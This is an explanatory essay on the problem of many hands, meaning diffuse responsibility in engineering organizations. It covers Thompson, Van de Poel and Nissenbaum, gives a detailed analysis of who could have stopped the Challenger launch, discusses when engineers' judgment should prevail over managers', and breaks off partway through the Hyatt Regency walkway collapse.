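# The problem of many hands inside engineering organizations

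## What is the problem of many hands?

The problem of many hands is the difficulty, or the impossibility, of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people in an organization contributed. Delft University of Technology teaches it with an invented case. A researcher studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material. The director of a fire brigade hires a designer, who uses the material in a new suit for the firefighters, and a cleaner washes the suits. The material turns out to become carcinogenic when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner develops cancer and dies. According to TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The Problem of Many Hands*, the four people's actions together led to the death, yet we cannot hold any one of them responsible.

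Each of the four did an ordinary job, and each can give a reason for not being to blame. The researcher was not making clothes, the designer is not a chemist, the director relied on the designer, and the cleaner washed what arrived in the laundry.

### Where the name comes from

The name comes from political theory. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, wrote about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He meant the phrase to echo "dirty hands", the philosopher Michael Walzer's 1973 term for the predicament of politicians who may have to do things in office that would be wrong in private life. Thompson complained that writers on dirty hands tended to picture a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. Modern governments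 do not work that way. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the article, writes that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for what these governments do.

People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top. Thompson called this the hierarchical model and distrusted it partly because leaders go along with it so readily. An official who announces "I accept full responsibility" seems courageous and reassures the public that someone is in charge, and the announcement often stops any inquiry into what everyone else did. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) added that such a leader typically suffers few consequences, at least in political organizations. Blaming individuals can also lead to real punishment for someone who could not have prevented the outcome.

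The collective model, which blames everyone together, has more philosophical support. An organization is better able than any of its members to pay compensation and to reform, and nobody has to suffer unfair blame. But Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if only the organization is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. An engineer who objected in writing would be judged the same as one who falsified a test result. The model also does not spare individuals, since members still feel the effects of a penalty and particular officials still have to carry out the reforms. Thompson accepted fining organizations but objected to holding only them responsible.

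His own answer in 1980 was to keep judging individuals by asking whether an official's acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought these familiar tests, suitably interpreted, would show more people to be responsible than either model suggests. The tests also allow one official to be more responsible than another without implying, as the law does, that each owes a proportionate share of the compensation. Although he had named the problem, he thought people gave up on individual responsibility too early. He later looked to the design of organizations for part of the remedy.

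### Two readings of the problem

In the Delft case, it is easy to confuse the conclusion that none of the four people is responsible with the conclusion that nobody can identify the person who is. The second can be true when the first is false, because a person can be responsible even if investigators never find out who it is.

On the practical reading, someone is responsible but outsiders cannot work out who, or who was responsible for which part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the problem this way and gives as a classic example the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Over two years in the 1980s, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims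 about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person, because any one person's negligence might not have been fatal without the rest. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that this does not remove moral responsibility, because many of those involved could have acted differently.

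*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) uses a stricter definition. It reserves the term for cases in which it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual responsible. Such a case is also called a responsibility void. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, which quotes this definition, describes the book's concern as the practical one of how to avoid being left with only the collective to hold responsible.

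Van de Poel and his co-authors use knowledge to explain how a group can be responsible when none of its members is. In a passage that Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* reproduces, they point out that what each person could foresee may differ from what all of them could foresee together. Suppose the Delft researcher knew which chemicals make the material dangerous but had no idea that anyone would wear it, while the cleaner knew exactly what was in the washing powder but nothing about the material. Neither could have predicted the cancer alone, but they could have predicted it together by sharing what they knew.

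Many definitions allow both readings. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) began from situations in which it is "very hard, if not impossible" to hold any individual responsible. Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands*, a textbook summary on engineering projects, likewise has "difficult or impossible". If the practical reading fits a case, better records and a more persistent investigator would help. If the strict reading fits, there is no one for the investigator to find, and the only useful response is to change the arrangements before the next project. Whether any real disaster fits the strict reading is disputed.

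A gap in responsibility need not be a problem. In 2011, Van de Poel and colleagues proposed using the term "problem of many hands" only where the gap is morally troubling, which they held depends on why we want to assign responsibility. If a fire brigade fully compensates the cleaner's family, the gap may matter little for the purpose of compensation, but the payment may do nothing to deter the next designer from skipping a test.

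### What "responsible" means

Some of the confusion comes from the word "responsibility". In the opening chapter of the 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel separates purely descriptive uses, such as saying that an earthquake was responsible for a hundred deaths, from five senses that carry a moral judgment or demand. The table applies these five senses to the fire-brigade suit.

| Sense | Meaning | In the case of the suit |
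|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A duty to see to it that something is the case | Someone ought to make sure that the suit is safe to wear and to wash |
| Virtue | A disposition to act responsibly | A designer asks about washing although nobody told her to |
| Accountability | A duty to account for one's actions and their outcomes | The director has to explain how the brigade came to choose the material |
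| Blameworthiness | The appropriateness of blame | It is fair to blame the designer for not testing a washed sample |
| Liability | A duty to put things right or to compensate | The brigade has to pay the cleaner's family |

Obligation and virtue are mainly forward-looking, because they concern what a person should see to or is disposed to take on. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking, because they usually concern something that has already happened. The two groups are connected. A shipping company, for example, may deserve blame for a disaster because it failed to meet an earlier obligation to provide qualified crew, good equipment and inspections. But a task in a job description is not always a moral obligation. Van de Poel's example is Adolf Eichmann, who had the task of transporting Jews to the concentration camps and may have had a moral obligation to see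 that the transports failed.

A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in September 2015, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned, accepting responsibility while denying any wrongdoing. He could consistently accept that he had to answer for the company and deny that he deserved blame. A gap in responsibility can therefore exist in one sense but not in another. For example, a company may settle every claim for damages while it remains unsettled who is to blame. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart therefore describe five versions of the problem of many hands, one for each sense of responsibility.

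### When blame is fair

Most of the philosophical literature concentrates on responsibility as blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share at least three conditions for it: the person contributed causally to the outcome, was in a position to know and consider the consequences, and was free to act otherwise. Van de Poel and his co-authors add wrongdoing and a general capacity for responsibility. The capacity condition excludes children and people with serious mental illness, but it is rarely at issue in an engineering firm.

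Under the but-for test, the ordinary test of causal contribution, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Delft researcher and the director both meet this low standard, but that does not make either of them the main cause, let alone blameworthy. In organizations, though, the test can also excuse too many people. Employees are often interchangeable, so "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is frequently true. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then no one is responsible. He therefore follows the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré in also counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Omissions count too, as when an inspector fails to inspect.

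The knowledge condition, which philosophers call the epistemic condition, is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to. "Knew" and "should have known" are different standards, with "all shades in between", as van de Poel told Quartz. Much of the argument about real accidents is over which standard to apply.

People at work rarely have no choice at all. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but a fair judgment has to consider which alternatives were realistically open to him.

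Blame requires wrongdoing as well as involvement. A person can knowingly and freely contribute to a bad outcome without being at fault, as a surgeon does when a patient dies in a necessary operation with known risks. Fault also requires something like an intention to harm, recklessness or negligence.

Whether anyone deserves blame for the suit depends on facts that the Delft case does not supply. The researcher contributed causally but seems to have done nothing wrong. If good practice requires a designer to test protective clothing under the conditions in which it will be used and cleaned, the designer should have known about the reaction, and the conditions for blame may well be met. If no reasonable test would have revealed the reaction, no one meets those conditions, and it becomes doubtful whether the brigade as a whole deserves blame either.

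### Why engineering organizations are prone to it

The term comes from government, but the conditions for the problem are common in engineering. Blame depends on what people knew, and specialization divides that knowledge among many engineers. An accident with a complex system seldom results from one mistake, and tracing its causes leads to designers, technicians, managers, regulators and users. Investigations into the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in late 2018 and early 2019 pointed to design errors, human errors, organizational culture and a lack of training.

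Engineers also build with parts that other people made, often for another purpose. The maker of a part can say that the buyer misused it, and the buyer can reply that the maker never stated the part's limits. Contractors make responsibility harder to assign, because the people involved then work for different companies. In April 2010, an oil rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of crude oil. Thompson wrote that four years later, the investigations and lawsuits had still not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible.

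Time adds to the problem, because people leave and what they built stays in use. Thompson observes that organizational procedures grow out of many decisions over a long period, and that some of the people who designed them have left. He also notes that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power did not know about it. The same is largely true of a machine that stays in service for decades.

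Software has all of these features. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. She returned to the subject as a co-author of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, who set out the four levels at which she had found many hands at work:

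1. The institution. Companies and other institutions produce software, and no one inside them is responsible for all the development decisions.
2. The modules. Scattered groups of engineers write different parts of a system, which often also depends on software from outside.
3. Other systems. The finished program interacts with further programs, which may be unreliable or may not fit together with it.
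4. The hardware. When a machine does harm, the fault may lie in the code, in the physical device or in the interface between them.

All four can operate at once. Nissenbaum's underlying point was that the decision that mattered in a mishap is often made somewhere other than at its most visible cause.

Cooper and colleagues extended the analysis to machine learning, in which developers train a model on data instead of writing out its rules. In their account, one group defines the problem, collects the data and turns the problem into a task that a model can learn. Another group may then choose a type of model and a training procedure, perhaps taking a design from another company. Developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they have chosen, and other people monitor the model once it is in use. These stages often repeat. A harmful bias might enter with the choice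 of data and grow during the selection of the model, in which case several groups helped produce it.

Developers have long borrowed code, but they now also borrow whole trained models, such as Google's BERT, an early language model, and adapt them to their own purposes. A model that one company trained for general use may not suit the narrow use another company has in mind. If this mismatch causes harm, and the original developer never specified what the model was suitable for, that developer may be partly to blame. The borrowed model is itself the work of many hands, so the problem recurs inside each component. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, so the difficulty they describe is closer to the practical reading of the problem than to the strict one.

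## How was the decision to launch Challenger made, and who could have stopped it?

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold, and their managers had overruled them. Most of the evidence about that decision comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission. The Commission questioned most of the people who took part in the decision, so the case is a good test of whether responsibility disappears when many people contribute to a disaster.

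### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a tube of steel segments that technicians stacked at the launch site. At each "field joint", a metal tongue on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around the tube to close the gap. Putty on the inside kept the flame off the rubber. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap, with the secondary ring as a backup. Thiokol's engineers had expected the metal parts to bend together under pressure, but a 1977 test showed that they bent apart, opening the gap by about a twentieth of an inch. The rings therefore had to spring outward fast enough to follow the moving metal, and rubber does this more slowly in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, told the Commission that sealing the joint with cold rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

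### The record of damage before 1986

The first objections came from inside NASA. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and in October 1977 one of its engineers, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the joint design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two protest memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol doubted that the opening of the joint would cause significant trouble.

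By 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. They moved the joint into Criticality 1, NASA's category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983. Several managers, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, still believed the secondary ring would seal in all but the worst cases.

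Meanwhile, the rings were coming back damaged. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, and nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight. Damage became common from 1984, after NASA raised the air pressure used to check the seals for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring that had sealed. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held about three times the pressure inside a booster. NASA and Thiokol kept flying on that basis.

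Two flights in 1985 should have undermined this reasoning. In January, after a severe cold spell, a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable". In April, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring also eroded somewhat, but it held.

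Thiokol also tested how quickly a squeezed ring recovered its shape when the metal moved away from it. A booster's joint opens in well under a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

Mulloy responded to the April damage with a "launch constraint", a formal order to resolve or explain a problem before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the same failure in a field joint could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters in August. In its charts, the company described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and stated that it was safe to continue flying if the seals passed their checks.

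### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA's launch reviews worked upward from Level IV to Level I. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their hardware at Level IV, and Marshall's project managers reviewed it at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, was at Level I. On the afternoon before the launch, Mulloy told the team preparing for it that he had no constraints to report on the boosters, as he later testified to the Presidential Commission.

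At about the same time, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Robert Ebeling, one of their managers, called Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald asked for a recommendation on a safe launch temperature and wanted it to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

A first, short conference call took place at 5:45 p.m. Two Marshall managers understood it differently, according to their testimony to the Presidential Commission. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was asking for a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. Reinartz decided not to take the matter to Aldrich, and he confirmed to the Commission that the decision had been his.

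The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people from Marshall and Thiokol at three sites. Boisjoly and his colleagues presented the history of O-ring damage and argued that cold would slow the rings. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he could not. He could only say that the forecast was far outside their experience, and that the soot from the cold flight of January 1985 had been "jet black". Lund then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

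NASA's managers objected. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past the primary rings on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to distinguish the flights with leaks from those without. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Two tests at 30°F gave him some support, since the rings had sealed at the booster's rate of pressurization, although in a test device and not in a real joint. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. McDonald remembered Mulloy asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and Mulloy agreed that he might have used some of those words.

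George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. He later said he had been appalled by Thiokol's reading of some of the data. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster program, said he could not recommend a launch given the engineers' conclusions. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

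The private discussion in Utah lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the rocket casings, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching before or after the discussion. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

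Four managers made the decision: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the general manager of the space division. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. They did not poll the engineers. Lund later tried to explain to the Commission why he had changed his mind:

> "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

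In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that the boosters were ready to fly. Lund said that the company was instead trying to show that night that they were not ready, and that he had not noticed the change. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, observed that the engineers could not have met this standard, because some of the earlier seals had not failed. They argued that the risk was unknown. No amount of data from past flights could have turned that argument into proof that the seals would fail.

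While the line was silent, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside the temperatures its motor was qualified for.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed a one-page statement and faxed it to both NASA centres. McDonald kept objecting in person after the call, and was told that the decision was not his concern and that his worries would be passed on as advice.

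Aldrich did not hear about the concern over the seals. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned him at about 11:30 p.m., but they discussed ice and the ships that were to recover the boosters. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two organizations had settled it. Lucas saw the fax and told no one above him. Another chance to stop the launch came at 9 a.m., when Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. The Commission judged Rockwell's warning ambiguous and found that ice did not cause the accident. But it thought that here too NASA seemed to want proof that launching was dangerous, when it should have wanted proof that launching was safe.

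Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at an estimated 31°F (−1°C). Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all later told Rogers, when he asked, that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### What the data could show

Thiokol's engineers made a weaker case in their charts than the flight record supported. The charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and both had leaks. Including every flight with damage would still have left the role of temperature unclear, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. To see the effect of temperature, the engineers also needed to include the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission later plotted the damaged flights alone and then all the flights together.

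According to the Presidential Commission's flight table, field joints showed erosion, leakage or signs of heat on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 flights at 66°F or above whose boosters NASA recovered.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used logistic regression to relate the chance of damage to temperature. From the 23 earlier flights with usable data, they found strong evidence that cold increased the damage. They estimated that the probability of a field joint failing catastrophically was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The University of Waterloo uses the paper to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

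The first figure is uncertain because it depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, and the statisticians calculated it with three years of hindsight. The second figure, a one-in-fifty chance of losing the crew on a mild day, suggests that the design was unfit to fly in any weather. But NASA distrusted calculations of this kind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

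Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers could have prevented the launch with a better chart. None of their 13 charts showed damage against temperature, and 92% of the temperature data was missing. Tufte drew a scatterplot of O-ring damage scores against temperature for all the flights. If the engineers had shown it to NASA, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather." Tog, in *From Tog on Software Design*, agreed that the chart would have saved the crew.

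Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that Tufte was blaming the engineers for not using information they did not have. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data, and received none of it. Robison and colleagues also argued that Tufte had measured the wrong things. His score combined several kinds of damage, but the engineers were afraid of one, hot gas passing a ring that had not sealed. He had also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ widely. On the day of the cold launch in January 1985, the air had warmed to 64°F while the rings were still at 53°F.

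Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his point about the missing data is strong, and it matters for the knowledge condition. The temperatures existed or could be calculated, as the Commission's table shows, so the two organizations together could have known what the engineers alone did not. Tufte's chart is therefore better evidence against the organizations than against the people who wrote the slides. Robison and colleagues concede that two flights made a weak basis for a trend and that the presentation could have been better. They also believe the engineers really wanted to stop all flights until someone had found and fixed the cause. The engineers lost that argument in August and fell back on a temperature limit, which was easier to attack.

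The lack of the chart was also probably not decisive, since the engineers persuaded Lund and Kilminster without it. The engineers' recommendation failed only after NASA's managers objected.

### Managers who gave in, or people who followed the rules?

The Presidential Commission blamed a flawed decision process and the people who ran it. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves and resolve them internally. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission held that managers at both organizations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident since.

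Lund's testimony supports it, since he said he had never before heard such comments from Marshall. But Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was no different from many others before a flight.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed their organization's rules and believed the flight was acceptably safe, rather than knowingly gambling with lives. She attributed the decision to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a design standard as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. At first, any damage to an O-ring surprised engineers and managers. Each time a shuttle came back safely, they analysed the damage, found a reason to accept it and widened the range of damage they expected. According to *Critical Issues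 in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan thought that poor communication between the layers of the agency, which she called structural secrecy, made this worse. She later wrote most of a chapter in the official report on the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, before which NASA had come to accept pieces of foam striking the wing.

The flight record fits her account well. Thiokol's engineers helped to write the justifications for flying, and Boisjoly told the Commission why he had been comfortable with continuing under normal conditions. Aldrich discovered after the accident that the booster project no longer classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Nobody had to file a report on it, so nothing about it reached his office through that route.

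Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's explanation replaced power with culture. In his view, managers had the authority to overrule their engineers and used it. The Presidential Commission also reported facts that are hard to reconcile with the idea that managers followed the rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint on the boosters. The 1983 waiver of the backup rule bypassed the board that was supposed to consider it.

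The Commission's and Vaughan's explanations differ mainly over the night before the launch. They are closer on the preceding years than they may seem, since the Commission also described how NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of damage they called acceptable. Vaughan's account is weaker on the final night. Normalization can explain why nobody grounded the shuttle in 1985, but it explains less well why managers set aside an explicit recommendation not to launch in conditions that nobody had yet come to regard as normal. It does help explain why managers thought the burden of proof was on the engineers.

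### What each participant could have done

Many people could have stopped the launch. Thiokol could have done so by keeping to its first answer, since Hardy would not go against the contractor. Reinartz or Mulloy could have done so by mentioning the dispute when they telephoned Aldrich. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known about the 53°F limit, and Lucas said that he would have objected had he known how many engineers were opposed. Both men were speaking in hindsight, but they had good reason to take a warning from the contractor seriously. The table applies the conditions for blame, chiefly knowledge and a realistic alternative, to the main participants. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence above, not a finding of the Commission.

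| Participant | What he knew | What he could have done | His excuse | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol engineer | The damage history and the effect of cold on the rubber | Spoken up when Reinartz asked for disagreement | He had done all he could, and managers had the right to decide | Largely. He had no authority, and had argued until nobody would listen |
| Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site | The engineers' objections | Objected on the open line, or called Aldrich himself | NASA's managers told him his concerns would go forward | Largely. He objected repeatedly in person and relied on what they told him |
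| Robert Lund, Thiokol vice president | The engineers' whole case, which he had presented | Kept to his recommendation | He did not notice that he was now being asked to prove danger | No. It explains his reversal, but he admitted he should have noticed |
| Jerald Mason, Thiokol senior vice president | The objections of Boisjoly and Thompson | Left the recommendation as it stood | The facts were open to judgment, so managers had to decide | No. Doubt about a seal with no sure backup was a reason to wait |
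| Joe Kilminster, Thiokol vice president | The engineers' advice, which he had first followed | Refused to sign | The data were inconclusive and the second ring would seal | No. NASA's own classification treated the second ring as unreliable |
| Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall booster manager | The damage, the launch constraint and Thiokol's first answer | Told Aldrich at 11:30 p.m. | It was a Level III matter, now resolved, and broke no launch rule | No. He had already kept a launch constraint from Level II against the rules |
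| Stanley Reinartz, Marshall shuttle projects manager | Thiokol's first answer and McDonald's continuing objections | Told Aldrich, as Lovingood had suggested | He had heard only questions, and the two sides later agreed | Only for the afternoon. By midnight he knew that McDonald still disagreed |
| George Hardy, Marshall deputy director of science and engineering | Thiokol's first answer | Asked the engineers what had changed their minds | He would not overrule the contractor, and nobody dissented | In part. He left the choice to Thiokol after criticizing its advice |
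| William Lucas, Marshall director | That some at Thiokol had wanted a 53°F limit | Told Moore or Aldrich that morning | Reinartz told him everyone agreed, and he was outside the reporting line | In part. Reinartz misinformed him, but he could still have asked or passed it on |
| Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, Levels II and I | Nothing of the teleconference | Stopped the launch | Nobody told them | Yes for that night. It is weaker for the seals in general, since headquarters had received a briefing in August |

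## When should engineers' judgment prevail over managers'?

Robert Lund changed his recommendation the night before the Challenger launch, after Jerald Mason asked him to put on his management hat. Mason's request makes sense only if the final decision belonged to managers. Philosophers and textbook writers have tried to work out when such decisions should belong to engineers instead.

### Why Lund should have kept his engineering hat on

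In his 1991 essay *Thinking Like an Engineer* (reissued by the Online Ethics Center in 2009), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that Lund should have refused. Engineering codes require engineers to put public safety first, and Davis held that a code of professional ethics is central to advising engineers and judging their conduct. He regarded such a code as an agreement among the members of a profession. An engineer who alone refuses to approve something dangerous can expect the employer to find another who will. If engineers generally refuse, each can say "as an engineer, I cannot do that" with some hope that the employer will give way.

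Lund had benefited from this arrangement, as being an engineer made people take his advice seriously. According to Davis, it was unfair to other engineers for Lund to drop their standard when it became inconvenient. Lund also had no good reason to make an exception of himself, since Thiokol already had other managers in the room and needed its vice president of engineering to speak for engineering.

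Davis, in *Ethics and engineering*, says the profession never accepts the defence that an engineer did not agree to its code, because people commit themselves to the code when they claim to be engineers. This explains why Lund had a duty to the public whatever his job title, but not how much risk that duty forbids. Edmund Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book of the same name, thought that judging engineering largely by the codes engineers had written for themselves led to "conflicting results".

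### A test for dividing the decisions

Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins proposed a more detailed test in their textbook *Engineering Ethics* (1995). Under their test, a decision belongs to engineers if it requires technical expertise or falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially those on public safety. It belongs to managers if it concerns the well-being of the organization, such as cost, scheduling or marketing, and does not force engineers to compromise their technical or ethical standards unacceptably. A safety question therefore does not become a management decision just because a lot of money depends on it.

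Suppose a company is about to ship 2,000 home stairlifts when one of its engineers finds that a spring in the brake wears out too fast. She estimates that one lift in 5,000 will at some point lose its brake with a rider on it. A stronger spring would reduce this to one in 100,000 but would cost $400,000 and delay the shipment by six weeks. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 lifts will fail in this way is about one in three with the old spring and about one in fifty with the new one.

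Estimating the failure rate is engineering work, and the finance director should not revise the estimate because the new spring is expensive. The $400,000 and the six weeks are management matters. Who should prevail therefore depends on whether shipping the old spring would be an unacceptable compromise. If the safety standard for stairlifts allows at most one failure in 50,000, shipping it would be unacceptable, and the engineer should prevail. Managers could still decide how to comply, such as by paying a faster supplier or cancelling the product. But if the old spring already met the standard, and the engineer wanted to spend the same money on a further small improvement, managers could reasonably refuse.

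The test is much less helpful if there is no standard. The new spring would prevent 0.38 expected failures, at a cost of about $1 million per failure prevented, not counting the delay. Engineers can do this calculation, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether $1 million is too much to pay to prevent an accident on someone's stairs, which is partly a value judgment. Neither the engineers nor the managers have asked the riders, who have the most at stake.

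Many managers are also engineers, as Lund was, so a job title does not show which kind of judgment someone is making. The test still works fairly well in these cases because it classifies decisions rather than people. It works less well when engineers disagree. If a colleague believes that the laboratory test exaggerated the wear on the spring, the company cannot decide what to do simply by following its engineers.

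### Who has to prove what

A rule about the burden of proof survives these objections. If competent engineers give a technical reason to doubt that a system meets its safety standard, the organization should wait until someone shows that it does. Managers keep their authority over cost and schedule, and they can be more cautious than their engineers. But they should not treat an engineer's inability to prove danger as evidence of safety, as managers did with Thiokol's engineers.

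This rule can apply even when engineers disagree with each other or are wrong. It also puts the value judgment at a better time, because the stairlift company would have to settle on an acceptable failure rate before it had a shipment waiting, while managers, regulators and customers could still influence the figure.

Taken literally, the rule would let one worried engineer stop any project forever, because nobody can prove that a machine is perfectly safe. So "safe" has to mean that the system meets the agreed standard, and somebody has to judge whether a doubt is serious. The rule also achieves little unless somebody has the power to enforce it against a manager with a deadline. Engineers have obtained that power through licences, independent technical offices and formal rights to dissent.

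### The licensed engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer generally has to put a personal seal on the structural plans for a large building. The engineer can hold up the project by refusing to seal the plans, and can lose the right to practise for sealing them carelessly. The best-known case of an engineer losing that right for careless sealing involved the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City.

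The hotel opened in July 1980 with three walkways hanging across its atrium, the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. On 17 July 1981, during a dance, the upper walkway fell onto the lower one and both fell into the crowd, killing 114 people. Hoke (2011), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports that the connections between the beams and the hanger rods were near failure even under the walkway's own weight.

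The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator found this hard to build and proposed hanging the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one, which roughly doubled the load on the upper connections. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, he vouched for it without doing a check he later admitted was necessary. Neither Duncan nor Jack Gillum, who sealed the drawings, reviewed the fabricator's detailed drawings of the new connection. A technician checked them, but the firm's policy called for a closer review of such connections. ENR's *Why Engineers Must Remember the Kansas City Hyatt Tragedy* adds that neither man had calculated whether the beam was strong enough in the first place.

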